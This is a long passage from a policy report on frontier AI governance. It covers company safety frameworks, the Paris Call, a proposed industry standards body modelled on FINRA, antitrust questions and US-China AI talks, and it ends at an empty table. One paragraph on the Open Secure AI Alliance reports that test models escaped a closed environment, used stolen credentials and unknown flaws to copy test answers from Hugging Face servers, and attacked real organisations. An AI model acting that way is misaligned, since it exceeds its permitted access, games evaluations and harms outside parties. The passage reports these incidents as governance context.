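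Neither score measures safety directly. Stelling and colleagues assessed what the frameworks commit companies to, so a company could score well by promising things it never does. The institute's index comes closer to measuring what companies do, but it gives them credit for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. These differences help to explain why Google DeepMind ranks below Meta in one review and well above it in the other. Anthropic and OpenAI lead both reviews, which makes their position more credible than any other company's.

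Both reviews found the thresholds too vague. Eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less for quantifying their thresholds, and many rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining how much help is meaningful. None sets a firm number for safeguards, such as the share of attempted jailbreaks that may succeed. The Seoul text requires that an outsider be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but an outsider would struggle to do so with thresholds this vague.

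xAI did use numbers, and its experience shows why they are not enough. Its framework accepts a model for release if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if it is dishonest less than half the time on a test that puts it under pressure to lie. Anyone with the tests could check those figures, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. The draft framework also had thresholds for cyber capabilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Grok 4 model exceeded them in July 2025, and the final framework, published in August, left them out.

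According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to their red lines, and some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. The Seoul text lets companies revise their approach if they publish the changes and their reasons, so a signatory can retreat from a pledge without breaking the commitments. Companies often revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's between September 2023 and 2026.

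The companies have a serious argument for these conditions. If one careful developer stops and its rivals continue, a less careful one may build an equally dangerous model a few months later. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would support a slowdown or pause if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that each could verify. But this makes the American companies' safety policies depend partly on what Chinese companies do, and the Chinese signatories have published no thresholds for others to match.

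### G42's framework beside an American and a Chinese one

G42's framework is the only one from a Gulf company. Its third place in SaferAI's ranking deserves some caution because SaferAI helped write the framework. METR did too, as G42 acknowledges. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's part and publish their reasons for each score, so readers can check for favouritism. G42 ranks third mainly because of its governance score of 38%, second only to Anthropic's. Its average in the other three areas is just under 20%, which would put it behind Meta and Google DeepMind.

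The table compares it with version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2025. No Chinese signatory has published a framework, so for China the table uses the one by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

| | G42 | OpenAI | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Biological threats and cyberattacks; perhaps autonomy and manipulation later | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves AI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control |
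| Thresholds | Descriptions of dangerous capabilities, tied to four levels of safeguards and four of security | "High" and "Critical" levels for each risk | Yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for unacceptable outcomes |
| When a model crosses one | G42 must reach the matching level of protection. If safeguards fall short, it restricts deployment; if security falls short, it pauses further development | At "High", OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before release. At "Critical", it needs them during development and halts until it has specified them | Past a yellow line, the developer adds safeguards and controls deployment. Past a red line, it does not release the model and may have to stop developing it |

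The frameworks are most alike on biology. G42's threshold is met by a model that enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or that helps to design much more damaging ones. OpenAI's "High" level applies to a model that gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A committee could quickly merge these two definitions, but it would need much longer to agree on a test, because neither company says how many novices must succeed, how far they must get or what help they may have from other sources.

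G42 says least about loss of control, which it mentions only as a possible future addition. Its most detailed promises concern theft. It scored 90%, the highest of the twelve companies, for describing how well model weights must be protected at each level of capability. At the higher levels, even a state-sponsored group should be very unlikely to obtain them. However, G42 wrote the framework for its own models, which few foreign intelligence services would try to steal. The more valuable weights in Abu Dhabi will belong to American developers that use its data centres.

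The frameworks also differ in who can approve a model. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, but the chief executive or an appointee makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. The Future of Life Institute wants the company to remove that power. G42 has a Frontier AI Governance Board that oversees compliance, and the company has promised internal audits, annual outside reviews and a transparency report. Its rule that development "must be paused" if security is inadequate is firmer than most. However, G42 is well behind the frontier and has probably never had to choose between that rule and an important release.

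### The Chinese industry commitments

Many Chinese companies that did not go to Seoul made promises at home. The AI Industry Alliance, a trade body with close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, published its AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. The first seventeen companies to sign included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, and more of China's leading developers made promises through the alliance than at the Seoul summit.

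A Carnegie Endowment article describes the Chinese commitments as mirroring the Seoul ones. Chinese signatories promise to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support research on frontier safety. An American developer could make most of these promises without changing its practices.

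The Seoul and Chinese commitments differ mainly in what a company must put in writing. The Seoul signatories promised to publish their own thresholds and to withhold a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The Chinese commitments focus on good practices and do not require a comparable public document, which makes them easier to sign and harder to check. A company can have a safety team without giving it the power to delay a release, and can test a model thoroughly without deciding in advance what result would be unacceptable.

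Chinese companies can argue that they have less need to write their own rules because they answer to a regulator. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers attributed the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to Chinese regulation, but called deference to government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. The companies' argument is weakest on biological weapons and loss of control, where China has mostly voluntary guidance.

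There are signs of interest in firmer commitments. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, published a report with contributions from people at Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance and test for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that outsiders be able to check and compare companies' safety commitments and follow them over time. The report does not represent the views of the contributors' employers, so it does not commit those companies to anything. Two researchers from SaferAI also contributed, so the same small organisation has now helped G42 write a framework, scored American companies' frameworks and advised on a Chinese-led report.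 People with this experience could do a lot of the early drafting of a common standard.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

On July 2, 2026, Rwandan President Paul Kagame, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the International Telecommunication Union, launched the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members. Tanner and colleagues' partial list of members includes the leaders of Estonia, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Singapore, the heads of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and Cohere. It includes nobody from the US government, China or the Gulf.

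The commission follows the model of an earlier one on broadband. Its first meeting, on July 8, gave priority to the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, a goal that has little to do with testing frontier models. The commission's main value for a safety standard is that it gives smaller countries regular contact with executives whose companies build or supply frontier AI. Kazakhstan's president, for example, could ask Anthropic's representative what happens to Kazakh users if Washington cuts off foreign access again, but the representative would not have to share test results with the commission.

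### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security deals with frontier risk more directly. French President Emmanuel Macron held talks in November 2026 with around 50 people, including heads of government, researchers and the leaders of major AI companies. Six countries and ten companies signed the call on November 9. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names France and Canada among the countries and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies. The signatories promise shared alerts about serious incidents, mechanisms for shutting models down, and outside testing "where appropriate".

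The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Google is planning a company-run standards body with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it does not object to common rules in general. The UAE signed a different text in Paris that week, a declaration on protecting children from AI that dozens of countries supported, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

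CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call is too weak. The call has no deadlines or common risk limits, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets a developer argue that outside testing is not appropriate for its newest model. The Seoul commitments were also voluntary, but they set a deadline and specified what kind of document companies should produce, so METR could later name the companies that had not published one. It will be much harder to tell in 2028 whether a company has broken the Paris Call.

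The call's defenders emphasise the direction it sets. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, Macron said participants in the talks had backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. The text, which the Dutch government also published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), starts from the view that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. On that view, an early text that both governments and developers will sign is better than a strict one that developers would refuse. The call also goes further than Seoul in one respect, because governments signed it together with the companies and so share responsibility for carrying it out.

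The history of the Seoul commitments gives this defence some support. When companies made them, safety frameworks were voluntary. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are now expected to have one, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to have one. Legislators found it easier to require something that several companies were already doing. However, the law may make only the more modest promises binding. In December 2025, just before California's rules took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than its voluntary one. No comparable law followed in China or the UAE, so the commitments stayed voluntary there.

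Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027. The United States, China and Saudi Arabia, the most important governments that did not sign the Paris Call, all belong to the G20. If Britain can persuade them to accept even the shared incident alerts, the Paris Call will have influenced governments beyond its signatories.

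## Could the leading developers run their own standards body?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that they would run themselves, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The plan is more ambitious than the Paris Call, which Google did not join. The three companies can probably found SAFA without anyone's permission, and they have the engineers and computing power that testing requires. But they cannot give it authority over a developer that refuses to join, or that joins and then ignores it.

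### From the lunch in Évian to SAFA

The idea reached heads of government on June 17, 2026, when about a dozen technology executives had lunch with the G7 leaders in Évian. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* describes what the heads of the three companies proposed there, based partly on unnamed people who knew about the discussion.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted the United States to lead a coalition that would shape international rules. Amodei's version included controlled access to frontier models and a chip trade that excluded China. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum that would set globally accepted testing standards and analyse risks impartially. His proposal has the most obvious room for a Chinese member. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026)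 also quotes his warning to the leaders: "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that Washington could lead, but the lunch produced no commitments. The proposal for American leadership was also awkwardly timed, since the US government had barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models five days earlier.

The first detailed plan came on July 14, in Hassabis's essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Hassabis proposed a body, mostly paid for by industry, that would work as follows:

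1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and updates them regularly. A model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "frontier-class", wherever it comes from and whether its weights are open or closed. Other models are exempt.
2. Developers voluntarily submit frontier-class models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests them for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories help where national security is involved.
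4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would help write the standards body's first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body would be working before the end of the year. Amodei preferred a government agency, like the US aviation regulator, with the power to block unsafe models.

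The White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body, but the order lost momentum after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new AI regulation. Officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. This account comes from Li Jia (2026), a reporter for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, who summarised reporting by the American technology publication The Information.

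On September 15 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, the body is not known to have launched.

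### What SAFA is supposed to do

Li describes four main tasks for SAFA. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for the people and firms that audit developers.

The third task could fix the main flaw in the Seoul commitments, which let each company define its own thresholds. If SAFA's members agreed on what "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon means, outsiders could compare their models for the first time. There is already demand for the fourth task, because Illinois will require audits and six companies have promised them to the White House, but there is no recognised qualification for a frontier AI auditor.

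The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also run tests. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. They wanted to add to CAISI's tests rather than replace them. A private body could pay for more computing power than CAISI, which has a $10 million budget. But it could not easily take over the classified tests, because testing whether a model helps to design a nuclear weapon requires people with clearance to know how one works.

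Li also lists people the group had discussed for senior posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR. The group had not yet contacted some of them. JRJ (2026), another Chinese financial site, reported that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming chief executive.

### How FINRA regulates Wall Street

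Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers. FINRA is a non-profit funded by the firms it regulates and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). Calling it a "self-regulator" is a little misleading, because nearly everything that makes firms obey it comes from federal law.

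FINRA membership is compulsory in practice, so a broker that dislikes the rules cannot leave and keep trading for the public. The Securities Exchange Act requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one for general securities business. More than 3,000 firms belong to it.

FINRA drafts its own rules, but it must file each proposed change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. Some routine changes take effect on filing. The SEC can also rewrite a FINRA rule on its own initiative.

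FINRA's staff inspect firms and can demand documents and testimony. If they find a violation, a hearing panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm, and an expelled firm generally has to stop dealing with the public. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling the broker Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a company out of business without government review.

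| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Almost every firm that trades securities for the public | Nobody at first; later, frontier models must pass its tests to enter the US market | Membership rules undecided, and no law requires anyone to join |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC | The body, under some form of federal oversight | The body itself |
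| What follows a breach | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | Later, exclusion of the model from the US market | No announced powers |
| Who hears appeals | The SEC, then a federal court | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who pays | Member firms | Mostly industry | Presumably the founders |

SAFA could copy some of the missing features by contract. Members could agree to pay fines, open their records to inspectors and accept arbitration, much as G42 did in its agreement with Microsoft. But a member that objected to a fine could leave without losing its customers.

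Suppose a member's new model fails SAFA's test for help with biological weapons, and the company releases it anyway because a rival is about to launch. SAFA could publish the result and expel the company. That would embarrass the company, perhaps badly, but the model would stay on sale. SAFA would also lose the member it most needed to restrain, along with a large share of its income if the member was one of the three founders. FINRA doesn't have this problem when it expels a broker, because it has thousands of others.

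California's SB 53 offers a partial way round this because it penalises large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. If SAFA required members to write its standard into their frameworks, the state could penalise a company that broke the standard, at least until the company revised its framework.

Congress could supply the rest by passing a law like the Securities Exchange Act that puts a federal agency in charge of overseeing SAFA. CAISI would be the obvious candidate, but it is small. The SEC spends about $2 billion a year, some 200 times CAISI's budget. That ratio exaggerates the difference because the SEC has many other duties, but an agency of CAISI's present size would still struggle to check a body run by three of the world's richest AI developers.

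### The Frontier Model Forum

Several leading developers already have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the industry non-profit in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes advice on safety practices, and in 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

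At its founding, the Forum required members to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety, and be willing to contribute to joint work. None of these requirements mentions nationality. But the safety requirement has no measurable test, so existing members can decide whether an applicant is committed enough. No Chinese or Gulf company is known to be a member.

Hassabis's benchmarks would be a fairer entry rule because a company could see in advance whether its model qualified. SAFA's designers had not settled on a membership system by September. They could use benchmark scores to decide which developers may join and vote, and audits to decide whether a member's safety work is good enough. If SAFA combined these decisions, as the Forum does, a company could lose its vote on the standard because its rivals thought poorly of its safety team.

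The Forum's history also gives some reason for modest expectations. According to Li's summary, one person who had worked with it told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation. SAFA would go further than the Forum if it qualified auditors and tested models, but it would mostly repeat the Forum's work if it only published advice.

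### Companies judging themselves

A body that depends on the developers for money, staff and access to models may hesitate to fail one of their products. A developer preparing to launch a model has billions of dollars at stake, and the other members may prefer a lenient decision because their own models will be reviewed next. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that in the week the plan became public, Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI.

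Hassabis's answer is to have a mostly independent board, secret tests and outside auditors. Supporters can add that industry also pays for FINRA, which has expelled many firms. An independent majority would help, but independence needs a strict definition. The scientific advisers SAFA's planners considered included Paul Christiano, a respected safety researcher. According to Li, he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and also advises CAISI. Few people have the necessary expertise, and most of them have worked for or with one of the founders.

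FINRA's record supports the reply less than it seems to, because FINRA operates under SEC oversight. SAFA would need some substitute for that oversight, such as a requirement to publish every test result, including failures. The companies have not said whether they would accept one.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to three of his largest competitors writing them.

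His worry has a precedent in the market for electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. In 1980 a private association in the United States was about to vote on allowing plastic conduit in its electrical safety code, which many local governments adopted as law. Makers of steel conduit recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that competition law applied to what the steel makers had done.

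An AI standard could exclude competitors without any such manoeuvre. If SAFA required developers to monitor users and cut off those who misuse a model, open-weight developers could not comply, because they cannot see who runs the downloaded copies. The requirement might still be sensible, because a model that helps people make weapons is more dangerous when nobody can withdraw it. So a rule that disadvantages open-weight developers is not proof of bad faith. SAFA would have to show that it had measured the danger and considered whether those developers could meet the same goal in another way, such as removing hazardous material from the training data.

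Hassabis would exempt all models below the frontier and give open-source developers seats on the board. According to Li, Meta and many open-weight developers would also fall outside the first round of assessments. This spares them the cost of testing but leaves a large gap in coverage. Hassabis told Axios that dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could appear in open models within 18 months. If SAFA later extends its tests to those developers, they will face rules they had no part in writing. It would be wiser to give them votes from the start, even if their models don't yet qualify for testing.

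### Competition law

Competing companies are usually allowed to agree on how to test a product, but agreeing on how fast to develop it is much riskier. SAFA's reported tasks concern testing, but the companies made matters harder for themselves by raising the question of development speed at the same time.

On September 12 Amodei called for an antitrust exemption that would let rivals coordinate a slower pace of development. Three days later Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, but the administration seems to hold a similar view, judging by Law360's headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In a private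 lawsuit that followed, the plaintiffs allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division had already agreed to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

Most competition lawyers who have commented see room for a standards body without an antitrust exemption. Hardly anyone on the expert panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted Congress to write a special rule. Several wanted guidance from the authorities, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a company's proposed plan. One thought a standards organisation could deal with safety under current law. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more freedom to work together on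 safety than the dispute over an exemption suggests.

Another expert on the Chamber's panel pointed to a limit on that freedom. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court refused to weigh safety against competition. An agreement among AI developers to delay their models for safety could fail for the same reason, whatever its merits.

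A 2004 federal law gives standards organisations some protection under competition law. Courts must weigh the benefits of their standards work against the harm to competition, and an organisation that notifies the authorities in advance is liable only for actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. The law does not protect the member companies themselves, and it covers only organisations with open participation, a balance of interests, fair procedures and a right of appeal. SAFA therefore has a legal reason to admit Cohere and the open-weight developers, apart from any question of fairness. It would also be safer leaving slowdowns to governments, because Hassabis's suggestion that the body could coordinate one is the riskiest part of the plan under competition law.

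### No public mandate

Nobody elected the three companies to decide how much risk the public should accept, and most of the people who would bear that risk live outside the United States. In September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, which a private American body would not provide.

The companies can reply that they asked for a public mandate and did not get one. A private standard would give legislators something they could improve later, as they did with safety frameworks. This is a good argument for starting with a private standard, but a poor one for letting SAFA set the limits of acceptable risk permanently. A law that adopted SAFA's standard could have a public agency set those limits while SAFA kept control of the test methods.

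Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, wants governments to step in sooner. In the Brookings commentary on the Évian lunch, he argues that the G7 should accept the executives' offer with two changes. Governments and civil society must help write the standards, and the standards must be enforceable, as the international standards against money laundering and bank failures are in practice. He would also extend the standards beyond technical matters to companies' market conduct, including whether they give other developers fair access to models and computing power.

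The two changes address the main complaints about SAFA fairly directly. The extension to market conduct is harder to defend as part of a frontier safety standard. The founders would fight it because it affects their profits, and a negotiation about access to computing power could delay an agreement on biological weapons tests for years. Governments could take up market conduct and safety separately. Wheeler's plan also begins with the leading democracies, so it offers no way to enforce rules on a Chinese developer.

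### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Other companies have begun writing their own rules. The Open Secure AI Alliance started on July 27, 2026 with about two dozen members, and eight days later it had more than 120, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Intel and Visa take part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined.

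The alliance formed after an embarrassing incident. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills. The models had used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to copy the test's answers from the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Anthropic then reported that three of its models had attacked real organisations during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

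In August, Hugging Face and four other companies, including Nvidia, led the drafting of guidelines called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Organisations could use the exchange to confidentially report security incidents, misbehaviour by AI agents and near misses. The alliance would warn those affected, look for failures that recur across its members and recommend fixes. It published the draft and invited anyone to comment, which SAFA's founders have not yet done.

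SAFE is narrower than SAFA. It deals with security incidents involving AI agents, and has no thresholds, pre-release tests or auditors. Both cover incident reporting, and reports in different formats would be hard to combine. SAFA could avoid this by adopting the SAFE format and adding what frontier developers need, such as reports on models they use only internally. Microsoft and Amazon belong to both the alliance and the Frontier Model Forum, so they are well placed to suggest this.

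### Could a Chinese or Gulf developer join?

US export law would be an early obstacle for some Chinese companies. Zhipu is on the Entity List, so American companies need a licence to send it many kinds of technology. A rule from 2022 makes an exception for some less sensitive technology that companies release while developing a standard for publication. Zhipu's engineers could therefore probably help write a public SAFA text. The exception is much less likely to cover a confidential meeting about a new way to break a model's safeguards, because nobody intends to publish that.

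Chinese developers that are not on the list would still have to share information with competitors and, indirectly, with a foreign government. In Hassabis's plan, developers submit their models before release, and US national laboratories help test them. Alibaba would be very unlikely to agree to that, or Beijing to allow it. OpenAI also would not want to tell Alibaba about a vulnerability it had not yet fixed. SAFA could reduce these problems by keeping its confidential reports separate from its public methods, and by letting Chinese developers use a qualified assessor in China.

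The third obstacle is American leadership, which Hassabis and Amodei present as an advantage. A Chinese company would be joining a body that its main competitors had founded, under the jurisdiction of a government that restricts its chip supply. RISC-V International, which maintains an open design for computer chips and has Chinese companies among its members, faced a similar problem. It moved its legal seat from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about political disruption. SAFA could do the same and reserve board seats by region, but export law would still bind its American members, and Washington might lose interest in giving legal force to a body it could no longer supervise.

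Without such changes, Chinese developers have little to gain from joining. If Congress made the tests compulsory for the US market, Chinese developers with American customers would have a reason to submit their models, but they could do so without becoming members. A developer that only posts weights online might not submit its models at all.

G42 faces much lower legal obstacles and has a published safety framework, but it lacks a frontier model. Zhipu's models are much closer to the frontier, but it has no published framework. Neither company would be likely to qualify under rules like the Forum's, which require both frontier models and a commitment to safety.

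A Gulf company could contribute more as a host. SAFA's standards will presumably cover the security of model weights, and OpenAI is to operate the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus that G42 is building. If SAFA created a membership class for data-centre operators, G42 could help write the rules that its own buildings must meet. The founders might welcome that, as MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Those investments would also give critics another reason to question SAFA's independence.

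## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI?

A company-run body is unlikely to attract Chinese developers, so a standard that covers both countries probably needs both governments' consent. Since 2024 the US and Chinese governments have both put three main points on AI in writing: humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the two governments will hold a dialogue on AI, and they will set up a channel for incidents. None of these limits what a developer may build or release. Officials have described further agreements, but usually only one side has reported them, and one government's remark doesn't commit the other to anything.

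### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that government experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to China-US Focus, they produced no decisions or joint statement. Each government published its own account.

The US and Chinese governments' accounts of their first talks on AI both call the talks constructive and say the two sides explained how they manage AI risks. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) adds that the US raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese government's account, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), omits this and instead records a Chinese protest against US restrictions. It also says China wants a global framework and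 standards, with the United Nations as the main channel.

Biden and Xi went further in Lima on November 16, 2024, two months before Biden left office, by affirming the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments' written accounts. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites earlier reports that the United States had been pushing a reluctant China to agree.

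The presidents also called for prudence in developing military AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) both include this call. But the main Chinese readout, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reproduces beside the American one, omits it and has only the sentence on nuclear weapons.

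That sentence covers only the decision to launch, not the systems that warn of an attack or recommend a response. A strike that a president ordered because of a false alarm from an AI system would still be under human control. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. He would rather have the two countries agree on specific red lines and then bring in Britain, France and Russia, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

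The Geneva channel lapsed after the change of US administration in January 2025. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. On May 19 the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI.

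The American account comes from interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state" actors (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). Trump said he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". When reporters asked which ones, he said they were the "guardrails that we talk about all the time" (QOSHE, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails with Xi*, 2026).

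Bessent said China was interested because the United States was ahead. Lizzi C. Lee, a specialist on the Chinese economy, gives a fuller explanation in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Shortly before the summit, Anthropic had released Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities, to a limited group of users. Chinese officials at first suspected hype, or a pretext for denying China access. They later worried that American companies could keep such models from China while Chinese telecoms and logistics networks remained exposed to them. If Lee is right, China wants protection from these models at least as much as rules for them.

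### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. He met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, with AI, trade and rare earths on the agenda. Bessent said he expected to cover both open-weight and closed models (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*).

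Bessent said the Americans had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI. Beijing had also called the earlier Geneva meeting the first, which suggests that the two sides were starting again in 2026.

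On September 24, hours before Xi spoke at the White House, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and said China's position was the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Xi then said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) summarises the Chinese readout, in which Xi also told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

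Over the next two days, both governments issued written statements announcing a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which match almost word for word. The statements are the closest the two governments have come to a joint document on frontier AI.

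The texts use different names for the technology. The White House used Trump's new name for AI, "super intelligence" or SI, and said both sides had agreed to it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text kept "AI". The difference is harmless if both terms mean the same thing, but many researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far more capable than any human, so whoever defines an "SI incident" will have to say which systems count.

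### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a specific definition.

Bessent reported a more substantial agreement, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. This would go well beyond the Lima agreement because it would also cover drones, targeting and cyberattacks. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. The Chinese account repeated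 Xi's phrase about human control of AI in general, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026).

| Meeting | In both governments' written accounts | From the US side only | From the Chinese side only |
|---|---|---|---|
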